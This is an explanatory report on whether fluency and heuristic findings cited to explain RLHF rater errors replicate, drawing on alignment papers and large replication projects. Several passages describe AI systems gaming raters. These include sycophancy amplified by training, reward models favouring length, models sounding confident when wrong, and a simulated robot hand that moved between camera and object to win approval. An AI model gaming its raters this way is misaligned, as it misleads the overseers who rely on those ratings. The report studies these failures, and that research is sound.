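# Do the psychology findings used to explain rater error replicate? Fluency, heuristics and the judging of AI answers

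## How psychology came to explain mistakes in rating AI answers

Companies that build AI chat systems train them partly on human judgments. They pay raters to score answers or pick the better of two, then adjust the system towards whatever the raters liked. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, worry that a system will learn to exploit raters' mistakes instead of giving better answers. To explain those mistakes, they often cite psychology findings that people trust what is easy to read, familiar, confident or quick to come to mind. Some of those findings have held up well when psychologists repeated the experiments and others have not, so it matters which ones an explanation relies on.

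Suppose someone asks a chatbot why northern winters are cold, and a rater compares two answers. Answer A is a smooth paragraph about the Earth's orbit carrying it farther from the Sun in winter, which is wrong because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. Answer B is correct, but it is two clumsy sentences about the tilt of the Earth's axis, with a typo, and the rater picks A.

The rater could have made that choice for many reasons. They may have already believed the orbit story, they may have been in a hurry and taken tidiness as a sign of care, or the paragraph may have been so easy to read that it felt true. Only the last explanation involves fluency, and nobody can tell from the choice alone which one is right.

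### From one choice to a trained model

The standard way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people give feedback on a model's answers. Second, another model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback so that it can score any answer without a human. Third, developers train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

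The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to convert raters' choices into scores. It sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If 60% of raters pick the orbit answer over the tilt answer, solving for the difference in scores puts the orbit answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The last step has an exact solution in theory, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use as their starting point in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how hard training pushes for it. With only two answers, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one grow by a factor of 1.5^β. If the untrained model produced the two equally often, the trained model produces the wrong answer 60% of the time at β =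 1 and about 88% of the time at β = 5, so strong training turns a modest preference among raters into a much larger bias in the model.

Random mistakes don't push the score towards the wrong answer. If raters know the right answer but lose attention on one pair in five and toss a coin, they still pick the right answer 90% of the time, and collecting more ratings makes that preference clearer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the general condition: independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent bias in one direction remains. Their paper concerns stressed raters and offers a hypothesis without rater data, but the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the bias. Agreement among raters is also weak evidence that they are right. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in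 text generation, notes that annotators can all agree on a judgment and all be mistaken.

Two conditions limit the damage from rater bias, though alarmed summaries tend to omit them. First, the bias must lead raters to choose the wrong answer more than half the time, which happens most easily when they could barely tell the answers apart to begin with. A bias that raises their error rate from 10% to 20% still leaves the right answer well ahead. Second, the model must already produce both kinds of answer. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of bad answers before training, so training barely shifts a model that almost never gives the orbit story.

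### Processing fluency

*Fluency shapes evaluations*, a theory review by Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), defines processing fluency as the subjective experience of ease or difficulty that comes with mental processing, such as perceiving, recalling, imagining or deciding. Felt difficulty is called disfluency. Below, "fluency" means this feeling in the reader, not the quality of the prose, so a contract in faultless English can still be very disfluent.

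A statement can be easy to process for many reasons. High-contrast print makes it easy to see, which psychologists call perceptual fluency. Familiar words and a coherent message make its meaning easy to grasp, which they call conceptual fluency. Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued in a 2009 review that these different sources of ease affect judgment in much the same way, which is why researchers feel justified in applying results about fonts to rhymes, or results about rhymes to repetition.

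The main theory, which owes a lot to Norbert Schwarz and Rolf Reber, begins with a reader feeling that a statement is easy to take in. People notice such feelings better than they notice their sources, so the reader attributes the ease to the statement rather than to the typeface. The reader then uses a folk belief about how minds work to draw a conclusion from that ease. Which belief they use depends on the question they are trying to answer. Someone judging truth implicitly reasons that things which fit what they know are easy to take in, so the statement is probably true. Someone trying to remember whether they have come across the statement before concludes that it is familiar, and someone judging how risky something is concludes that it is safe.

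Ease may also affect judgment more directly. On the account that Winkielman and colleagues call hedonic marking, ease is mildly pleasant in itself, and that feeling makes people like whatever they are looking at a little more.

Judging a statement by how easy it is to process can be reasonable, because familiar, coherent statements are easier to process and may well be true more often than strange and incoherent ones. It misleads readers when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the font or copy-editing. The theory therefore predicts that a reader who realises that bad print caused the difficulty should stop treating the difficulty as a sign that the statement is false.

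The theory also predicts that ease can sometimes lower a reader's opinion of a text, which makes it harder to apply to raters than the slogan "easy means true" suggests. A reader who finds a text easy might conclude that the writer is skilled, or that the writer is simple-minded. Winkielman and colleagues describe people valuing difficulty when they believe that effort goes with worth, and disliking a political message they disagree with more because it is clear. So an expert rater could mark the smooth orbit paragraph down as glib. To predict which way a rating will go, researchers need to specify the raters' beliefs and goals in advance, and people who apply the theory to AI training rarely do.

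### Heuristics

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, their 1974 article in *Science*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used "heuristic" more narrowly than its everyday sense of a rule of thumb. They meant a shortcut in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one about a probability or a quantity. Such shortcuts usually work well enough, but when they fail, the errors go in a predictable direction. They described three of these shortcuts. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical case. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little.

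Their best-known demonstration uses a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be so, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People make this mistake because the description resembles a feminist and they judge probability by resemblance.

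Fluency and heuristics overlap at availability, since ease of recall is one kind of fluency, but elsewhere they are distinct. A rater who replaces "is this correct?" with "does this look like something an expert would write?" is using a shortcut that would work the same way if the paragraph were hard to read. Length and confident tone are cues, features of an answer that can sway a rater whether or not they track correctness. Showing that raters follow a cue does not explain why they follow it.

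### The psychology that alignment authors cite

The early texts borrow from Kahneman and Tversky and have little to do with fluency. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expect people who answer questions directly to show mostly "Type 1" thinking, or fast heuristic judgment, whereas trainers would want some slow deliberation too. They cite the 1974 article and Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Nobody knew whether people were good enough judges to train an AI on, and Irving and Askell use the psychology to argue that social scientists should find out by experiment.

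Casper and colleagues focus more on working conditions. They attribute mistakes to lack of interest, fading attention, time pressure and "human biases", citing Pandey and colleagues (2022) and Chmielewski and Kucker (2020). They add that raters whose pay depends on the number of examples have a reason to cut corners. They mention cognitive biases once more, alongside common misconceptions and false memories, but the only citation there (French, 2019) is for false memories. They also say that models trained by RLHF can get better feedback by sounding confident when they are wrong, but they cite no fluency study for this claim.

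By 2025, AI researchers were borrowing more from psychology. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Tversky and Kahneman, Kahneman's book and a 2003 paper by Evans for the general point that heuristics can lead people to decisions they would reject on reflection. It then lists specific biases that "could influence" raters, each with its own reference: primacy and recency effects, egocentric bias, acquiescence and several more. Most of these references predate chatbots. The paper's most specific suggestion is that raters who are tired, or who don't know enough to judge an answer, fall back on a rule that longer is better, which the reward model then exploits. The citation nearby is for length bias in reward models, not for raters using the rule. The paper also offers another explanation, in which raters make no error. They reward informative answers,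 which happen to be longer, and the reward model learns to favor length.

The text that relies most on fluency is *Verbalized Sampling*, in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why chat models, after training, keep giving the same few stereotyped answers. They blame "typicality bias", a preference among raters for conventional text, which they attribute to four "well-established findings in cognitive psychology". They use mere exposure (people like what they have met before) and availability to explain why frequent or easily recalled content seems more likely and more likeable. They use processing fluency, citing Alter and Oppenheimer as well as Reber, to support the claim that people automatically perceive easy content as truer and better. The fourth finding is schema congruity, the idea that people accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already think.

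Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They modelled the helpfulness rating as true quality plus α times the log-probability that an untuned language model gives the text, a stand-in for how typical it is. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07, so raters did favour typical text. By their mathematics, even a small positive α matters because training raises the original probabilities to a power greater than one. At a power of three, an answer that was twice as likely as an equally good rival becomes eight times as likely.

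The test can't show why raters called typical text more helpful. Such text may be clearer or better organised, so the raters could be right. Nobody measured how easy the answers felt to read. Both answers in every pair were also rated equally correct, so the result doesn't bear directly on the winter case, where a rater has to prefer a polished wrong answer to a correct one.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, return to the older tradition. They cite the Linda problem as a famous example of bias and anchoring in doctors to show that bias can have serious consequences. They also suggest that prospect theory, in which people feel losses more than equal gains, may apply to raters' preferences. They propose having a language model guess which ratings bias has affected and giving those ratings less weight. To test this, they took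 questions designed to mislead people and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. This is a fair test of the remedy, but no raters took part, and the 3:1 ratio is an assumption about how raters behave.

### Three claims in one

An argument of this type usually contains three claims: raters err, they err because of fluency or some named heuristic, and a trained system will exploit the error. Authors move from one claim to the next, often within a paragraph, though each needs its own evidence.

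Raters make mistakes, and showing this hardly requires psychology. Casper and colleagues report a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

Presumably a good share of rating errors come from plain misunderstandings. Irving and Askell describe an informal trial in which two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, one of them lying, and a layperson had to say who was honest. The layperson picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question, which the honest debater never noticed and so never corrected.

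A system can also exploit raters who are not using a mental shortcut. In a case that Casper and colleagues retell, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object. The viewers could not see the difference. In this report, rater exploitability means the degree to which a system can gain approval through raters' systematic errors, whatever their cause, instead of through better answers.

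Shapira and colleagues come closest to measuring the last link. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed something false, and sampled 64 answers that went along with the false belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeable answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, generating more candidate answers and keeping the top scorer made agreement with the falsehood more common. On the rest, the same procedure made it less common, so the results don't support the claim that RLHF always encourages flattery. The mechanism doesn't depend on why raters might favor agreeable answers, and Shapira and colleagues offer only conjecture about the reason. Perhaps the agreeable answer feels more supportive, or perhaps the rater shares the user's misconception.

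The psychology mainly helps predict what will correct a mistake. If the rater made the winter mistake because one answer was easier to read, putting both answers into the same plain style should fix it. If the rater believes the orbit story, restyling won't help, and the rater needs to learn the astronomy.

### How big is an effect?

A bias can be real but too small to matter, so the size of the effect is important too. Psychologists usually report it as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within a group. For example, if people who read a statement in clear print rate its truth at 4.2 on average, people who read it in faint print rate it at 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d = 0.2. A similar measure, g, corrects for small samples.

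For two independent groups, d can be converted into the chance that a random clear-print reader gives a higher rating than a random reader from the other group. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, the difference between the two readers' ratings has a standard deviation of σ√2, so that chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

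| d | Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the other | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 2.5 to 1 |

Effects measured within the same person do not convert this way. In many fluency experiments, each participant judges both the easy and the hard statements. Researchers then often divide the average difference between the two ratings by the spread of those differences, which excludes variation from some people rating everything high. If the ratings correlate at 0.8 across people, the same 0.2-point shift yields an effect size of 0.32 because the divisor is smaller, and about 62% of people rate the easy statement higher.

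Rating two AI answers side by side is a within-person task too, but neither kind of number measures how often polish flips a choice from right to wrong, which is what an alignment researcher would most like to know. That depends on how strongly the rater already favored one answer. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations will sway someone who was wavering between the Earth's orbit and its tilt as the cause of the seasons, but it will have very little effect on someone who remembers that January is summer in Australia.

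## How often findings of this kind replicate

When researchers repeat a published psychology study, they get the same result about half the time, and the effect they measure is usually less than half the original size. Those two figures are a sensible starting point for judging any finding about fluency or heuristics, before looking at the evidence specific to it.

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to find ways to measure how credible published research is. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's replications. They started from a random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education and similar fields. Teams then repeated the studies they had the money and expertise for, covering 274 claims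 from 164 papers.

All the claims were positive results, meaning the original researchers reported finding something. Tyner and colleagues' main criterion for a successful replication was a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. A result is usually called significant if, were there no real effect, chance would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. By this criterion, 49.3% of papers replicated. Another 40.4% had no significant result in the replication, and 9.7% had a significant result with an opposing pattern.

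The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation, r, of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so these correlations correspond to d = 0.20 and d = 0.52. At d = 0.20, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group only slightly more than half the time.

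### Psychology's own record

In SCORE, 49.0% of the 58 psychology papers replicated, about the same rate as for the other papers. That is better than psychology's reputation, which comes largely from an earlier project. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the original studies, 97 had reported positive results. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have been significant again, but only 35 were. The replication rate was 25% in social psychology and 50% in cognitive psychology. Research on how people judge truth or probability draws on both fields, so it isn't obvious which rate fits it better.

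Two other projects chose better-known findings. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 classic and newer studies with thousands of people each, and 15 replicated. The claim that a hard-to-read font improves reasoning was among those that did not. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to this topic, covering 28 much-cited studies in social psychology and in judgment and decision making. Sixteen of them (57%) replicated. Forecasters who bet on the results had expected 70% to replicate, so even people who follow this research tend to trust it a little too much.

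| Project | What the researchers repeated | Share replicated | Typical effect, original and replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies from 2008 | 36% | mean r 0.40 and 0.20 |
| Klein and colleagues | 28 classic and newer findings | 54% | median d 0.60 and 0.15 |
| Tyner and colleagues, psychology only | 58 papers from 2009–2018 | 49% | median r 0.29 and 0.11 |
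| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 classics on social behaviour and judgment | 57% | not compared here |

None of these samples is a random draw from the findings that alignment authors cite. For instance, Chandrashekar and colleagues' coordinator picked studies partly for their influence. Still, a famous judgment finding seems to have about an even chance of replicating, perhaps slightly better. The typical replication effect in each project includes both successes and failures close to zero, so the effect in a finding that does replicate will usually have shrunk less than the table suggests.

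A reader can also adjust the odds that a particular study will replicate. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, original studies with stronger statistical evidence replicated more often, and those with surprising findings replicated less often. The original researchers' experience made hardly any difference.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) points out that SCORE's papers stop at 2018 and that reforms over the past decade may have raised the rates for newer work. Any such improvement matters little here, since most of the psychology in the alignment papers is older than the reforms.

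### What counts as success

Tyner and colleagues scored their replications in thirteen ways, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The rate varied partly because not every measure could be applied to every study, but most of the measures also test different things.

The significance test checks only whether the new effect differs from zero. The strictest measure checks whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes that fit the new data. The most lenient measure pools the old and new data and checks whether the combined effect differs from zero. Every original study reported a positive result, so including its data makes a positive combined result more likely.

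A 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman replicated by one of these measures but not by another. People imagined buying a cheap item and an expensive one, and then learned that a branch 20 minutes away sold one of them for $5 less. To save $5 on the cheap item, 68% said they would make the trip, compared with 29% to save the same $5 on the expensive one. The odds of going were 4.96 times as high when the discount was on the cheap item.

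Klein and colleagues repeated this with 7,228 people and got 49% against 32%, an odds ratio of 2.06. A gap that large in a sample that size would almost never arise by chance, so in that sense the finding replicated. But the original odds ratio of 4.96 is far above the new confidence interval of 1.87 to 2.27, so by the strictest measure the finding failed to replicate.

People do seem to make this mistake, but the 1981 experiment probably made it look much more common than it is.

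A finding can also count as replicated when the new effect is much smaller than the original. In another study that Klein and colleagues repeated, 77 people had read about a water shortage, and those who saw the people involved described as "consumers" trusted them less than those who saw them described as "individuals". The original effect was d = 0.87. In the replication, with 6,608 people, it was d = 0.12. That is still statistically significant, so this study also counts as a successful replication.

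The "small telescopes" test separates the two cases. Under this test, a replication fails if its effect is clearly smaller than the effect the original study would have had a one-in-three chance of detecting. For a study of 77 people, that threshold is about d = 0.35, so the "consumers" finding fails and the $5 finding passes comfortably. The rationale is that a study too small to detect an effect of 0.12 can't have been good evidence for one, even if the effect exists.

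The opposite error is also possible. A small replication can find almost no effect and still pass an interval test, because its interval is wide enough to include the original estimate.

### Why published effects are too large

Much of the shrinkage comes from publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of all the results in a subsample of 200 papers were statistically significant. Researchers would need very large samples or unusually accurate hypotheses to get significant results that often.

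Publication bias hides failed studies and exaggerates the effects found in successful ones. Suppose that clear print makes statements seem truer by d = 0.2, and that a hundred labs each test this with 20 people reading clear print and 20 reading faint print. The standard error of the measured effect is then about √(2/20), or 0.316. A significant result has to be about 2.02 standard errors from zero, so a lab has to measure an effect of at least 2.02 × 0.316 = 0.64, more than three times the true effect.

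A lab that measures the effect perfectly gets 0.2, which is too small to publish. About nine of the hundred labs will get 0.64 or more through luck, and their results will average around 0.8. If journals publish only those nine, every published study will overstate the effect at least threefold and the literature will look unanimous, even if nobody cheats.

The exaggeration then misleads researchers who try to repeat the work. A careful researcher who believes the effect is 0.8 will calculate that 42 people per group give a 95% chance of detecting it (the study's statistical power). But the real effect is 0.2, and the same study has only about 15% power to detect it, so it will probably fail to replicate an effect that exists.

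SCORE has a milder version of this problem. Its replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original, but they had less power to detect smaller effects. The median replication had 545 people, and a simple study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

Larger samples remove most of this exaggeration. With 394 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d = 0.2, and any observed effect above 0.14 is significant. Significant results then average about 0.22, so the published average is only slightly too high even if journals print only those.

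One failed replication only slightly weakens the case for an idea like processing fluency, which rests on dozens of experiments. But dozens of small, successful experiments are weaker support than they look, so later meta-analyses of repetition and of ease of recall try to correct for missing null results.

### When a real effect fails to replicate

A success rate of 50% could mean that the originals that failed were mostly false, or that they were mostly true but exaggerated. On his blog, Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack tried to distinguish between these possibilities by examining the strength of the evidence in 222 original results from SCORE and the 2015 project. He estimates that at most 6% of them were false positives, though the uncertainty in his model allows for up to 26%. Even if the figure were 26%, many of the originals that failed would have been reporting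 real effects.

Schimmack's model also implies that 68% of the results should have replicated in new samples of the same size. Only 42% did, although many replications used larger samples. He concludes that the effects themselves were often smaller in the replications, which could happen if the people, materials or circumstances had changed.

A replication can fail because circumstances have changed since the original study. One original study looked at plumbing firms that chose names starting with "A" or a number to come first in the Yellow Pages. A replication in 2020 found no such effect, because customers had moved to Google. Among the originals with the strongest evidence, 21 of 24 close replications succeeded, compared with 6 of 12 looser ones. These figures are suggestive at best, because the numbers are small and Schimmack used language models to judge which replications were close.

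Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often blame the population or the setting. Klein and colleagues tested this explanation by running each study in about 60 samples, drawn from a pool that spanned 36 countries and territories. Results varied between places for 11 of the 28 effects, but these were mostly the large ones. Only one effect that averaged close to zero varied detectably. A finding that disappears overall would therefore rarely hold in a particular group of people. Every site used the same materials, so the results provide little evidence about failures caused by changing them.

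Large samples deal with bad luck and low power, but not with researchers' freedom to choose among analyses. The Center for Open Science describes a part of SCORE in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect in units of d, although 74% reached the same conclusion. A researcher who can try several analyses and report the most flattering one will therefore tend to exaggerate. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, makes that much harder. It also makes it harder to bury a null result.

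Neither remedy helps if the materials no longer work. To address this, the SCORE teams got the original materials where they could and had their plan reviewed in advance by other researchers, including an original author if one was willing.

Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share the same flaw, so a successful replication can also mislead. If readers rate statements in faint print as less true, repeating the experiment will confirm that effect but won't show that fluency causes it.

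### Looking up a single finding

FORRT, the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training, keeps a public library of replications called FLoRA. Each entry links an original study to a later attempt to repeat it and usually labels the outcome as successful, failed or mixed. The labels follow the replication authors' own account, and the library holds no effect sizes or other statistics. So the $5 finding and the "consumers" finding could both appear as successes, even though one is more than three times the size of the other.

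FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* lists 979 studies with successful replications, 770 with failed ones and 586 with mixed results. These counts don't give a reliable success rate because the library's coverage depends on which fields its volunteers have worked through so far. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* describes the library as neither representative nor comprehensive.

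For the same reason, a missing record is not evidence for or against a finding, and it leaves the odds of replication at roughly even. The library includes a study only if the researchers set out to repeat a specific earlier one and said so before giving their results. A study that tests the same idea with new statements and a different font, and never uses the word "replication", may well not appear. A replication may also exist that no volunteer has entered, or nobody may have tried one.

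## Replications of the claim that hard-to-read text improves thinking

*Overcoming Intuition* (2007), by Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues, reported that people reason better when the text is hard to read. FORRT lists one replication of it, which failed, but researchers have repeated the paper's first experiment at least 18 times and found a significant benefit once.

If the claim were true, AI companies could cheaply improve their ratings by showing raters the answers in a faint or awkward font, because the raters would check them more carefully.

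### Forty students and three problems

The first experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short maths problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind almost at once. The best-known one asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The maths is easy, but it is hard to notice that the first answer needs checking.

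Alter's team gave the test to 40 Princeton students at the campus centre. Half of them got it in black 12-point type and half in pale grey 10-point italics. All three problems were answered correctly by 10% of the students who read the black type and 65% of those who read the grey italics. The average score out of 3 was 1.90 with the black type and 2.45 with the grey italics (d = 0.71).

The team proposed that students mistook the difficulty of reading the problem for difficulty in the problem itself, and so distrusted their first answer and thought again. The paper's three other experiments, which used hard-to-read lettering, furrowed brows and logic puzzles, all had results in the same direction.

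With 20 people in each group, 0.71 is only slightly above the threshold of about 0.64 for a significant result. Those percentages represent 2 students out of 20 and 13 out of 20.

### Longer thinking, same answers

Three labs independently tried to build on the finding, had trouble reproducing it, and published together. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with various reasoning problems in which the font made no difference to people's accuracy, their confidence, or how right their first answer felt.

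People did take longer on the hard-to-read problems, and not just because they read more slowly. When Thompson and colleagues asked for a quick first answer, people gave it equally fast in both fonts. The hard-to-read font slowed them only when they reconsidered. But the extra thought didn't lead them to change their answers more often, and Thompson and colleagues suspect that most people used it to justify their first answer.

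Thompson and colleagues gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to three samples and found no significant effect of a hard-to-read font on average scores. Scores were higher with the hard font at the Technion in Israel (2.09 against 1.84), but lower among Canadians recruited online and students in Saskatchewan. In two of the samples, the hard font seemed to help those with the highest cognitive ability. Because Alter's participants came from elite universities, Thompson and colleagues proposed that this benefit might explain the original result.

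Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley (2013) replied in *Disfluency prompts analytic thinking* that the new results fitted their theory, which holds that difficulty makes people think more deeply, but that whether they then reach the right answer depends on other factors. They also argued that the problems were too hard for students at less selective universities, who would have failed however long they thought.

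Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, replied that the Technion students got about two-thirds of the problems right, about the same as the Princeton sample. Even among the Technion students, only the top scorers seemed to benefit from hard-to-read text.

Alter and colleagues are right that a person can think hard and still be wrong, but that is a poor defence of using a hard-to-read font to reduce rater error. An AI company wants its raters to be right, and it doesn't benefit if they think longer and reach the same wrong answer.

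### Seven thousand more people

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) settled most of this question. It pooled the original experiment with Thompson and colleagues' three samples and 13 new ones, 7,367 people in total. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 with the clear font and 1.42 with the hard one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved with the hard font to 0.05 more. Even the upper limit amounts to less than two extra right answers per hundred questions. The pooled data would almost certainly have revealed an effect a quarter the size of the original.

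Of the 17 experiments, only the original found a significant benefit. (Meyer later heard of one more success, in a classroom at Dartmouth, and one more failure.)

Almost all of the original difference came from one problem: if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The correct answer is 5 minutes, but the tempting answer is 100. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard font answered correctly, compared with 4 of the 20 with the clear font. On the bat-and-ball problem, which popular accounts often use to illustrate the effect, the hard-font group did slightly worse.

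Meyer and colleagues had data from another 300 Princeton students, half of whom solved the widget problem. If the clear-font group had solved it at the same rate, the original p-value would have been 0.36, far from significant. Most likely, then, the hard font did not help the Princeton students, and the clear-font group happened to include few people who could solve the problem.

Meyer and colleagues also searched for any group or setting in which the hard font worked.

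| Who took the test, or how | People | Average with clear font | Average with hard font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7,367 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| Yale undergraduates, four studies | 623 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| On paper | 1,489 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| On a screen | 5,878 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| In a public place | 718 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Online | 5,473 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| In a laboratory | 1,176 | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| Had never seen the problems | 3,998 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
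| Had seen at least one before | 3,369 | 1.74 | 1.72 |

None of these differences is significant. Meyer and colleagues also found that the effect of a hard-to-read font did not depend on ability, whether they measured ability by a standard intelligence test, SAT maths scores or education. This largely undermines the suggestion that hard fonts help clever people.

In two of the studies, the researchers also tested the objection that the problems were too hard, by telling people afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and letting them try again. With that hint, 2,145 of 5,325 people solved all three problems, so they evidently knew enough maths and should have benefited from a little more caution. Yet before the hint, their scores had averaged 2.46 with the clear font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one.

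The 17 results differ from each other by about as much as chance alone would produce. Defenders of the claim could still suggest that the effect depends on some other condition that nobody has measured, but there is very little variation for such a condition to explain.

The hard-to-read font slowed people down, from a typical 50 seconds to 53 in the four studies that recorded times. Only the most able participants took longer, and they didn't score any better. Meyer and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret this.

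### Syllogisms, bets and an epidemic

The paper's fourth experiment used syllogisms, in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For example, if all the artists are beekeepers and some of the beekeepers are chemists, it doesn't follow that any artist is a chemist. Forty-one students tried six syllogisms. Alter's team analysed only the two medium-difficulty ones, on the grounds that nearly everyone solved the two easy ones and hardly anyone solved the two hard ones. On those two, students with the hard-to-read font got 64% right and the others got about 42%.

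Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment in Many Labs 2. At the original researchers' suggestion, the main analysis included only people tested in English in a laboratory, because someone at home could zoom in on the text. Among those 2,580 people, the effect was d = −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.01), compared with 0.64 in the original. The effect was also −0.03 across all 6,935 participants. When Klein and colleagues analysed the original two syllogisms, the hard-font group again did very slightly worse.

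*A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) reports the best result in favour of hard fonts since then. The framing effect is the tendency to play safe when a choice is described in terms of lives saved and to gamble when the same choice is described in terms of lives lost. In the preregistered third experiment, 732 participants read a well-known scenario about an epidemic. With a clear font, 68% chose the safe option when the wording was about survivors and 36% when it was about deaths. With a hard font, the figures were 62% and 42%, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 20.

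This result is weak, even though the study was careful. Its p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only a change in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.09 on the usual two-sided test. The paper also reports a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models account for the same data. It favours the model in which the font does not change the framing effect by about 6 to 1. In the second experiment, the framing effect was larger with the hard font in all four scenarios. Korn and colleagues had warned those participants that the font might be difficult, which may have led them to discount the feeling of difficulty. It is equally possible that the font has no effect and the results vary by chance.

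Meyer and colleagues found something similar with football bets, where people tend to back the favourite even when the terms of the bet cancel out its advantage. Across 20 experiments with more than 12,000 people, 61.5% backed the favourite when the question was in a clear font and 60.0% when it was in a hard-to-read one. That small difference appeared only when answering "yes" meant backing the favourite, and not when people picked one of the two teams.

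### Hard fonts and memory

In 2011 Oppenheimer, Connor Diemand-Yauman and Erikka Vaughan made a similar claim about learning, reporting that people remembered more of what they read in a hard-to-read font, first in the laboratory and then in a school. Blake Harvard describes the school study in *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving*. Ohio teachers who taught two sections of the same course gave one section its usual handouts and slides and the other the same materials in hard-to-read fonts. The pupils were 15 to 18, and the trial lasted from a week and a half to a month. Pupils given the hard-to-read fonts scored consistently higher on classroom tests.

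A finding like this appeals to teachers because changing a font costs nothing. Harvard, who teaches high-school psychology, recommended the idea in the same post and then added a note about the failed replications on the maths problems.

Meyer and colleagues thought memory might be an exception, since several groups had found a benefit by then and reading words slowly might help people remember them. But a later meta-analysis, *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes* (Xie, Zhou and Liu, 2018), went against this too. It combined 25 papers with 3,135 participants who learned from hard or easy material. Most of the studies varied the font, and others used poor audio or hesitant speech.

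| What the researchers measured | Effect of harder text (d) |
|---|---|
| Recall of the material | −0.01 |
| Applying it to new problems | 0.03 |
| How well people expected to remember it | −0.43 |
| Time spent studying, when people set their own pace | 0.52 |

People given hard-to-read text noticed the difficulty, studied for longer and expected to do worse, but remembered the same amount. Xie and colleagues checked 13 possible conditions, including prior knowledge, the length of the study period and whether people expected a test, and none reliably changed the effect on recall. Critics in the same journal later found errors in the coding and the effect sizes, so the exact figures may be off.

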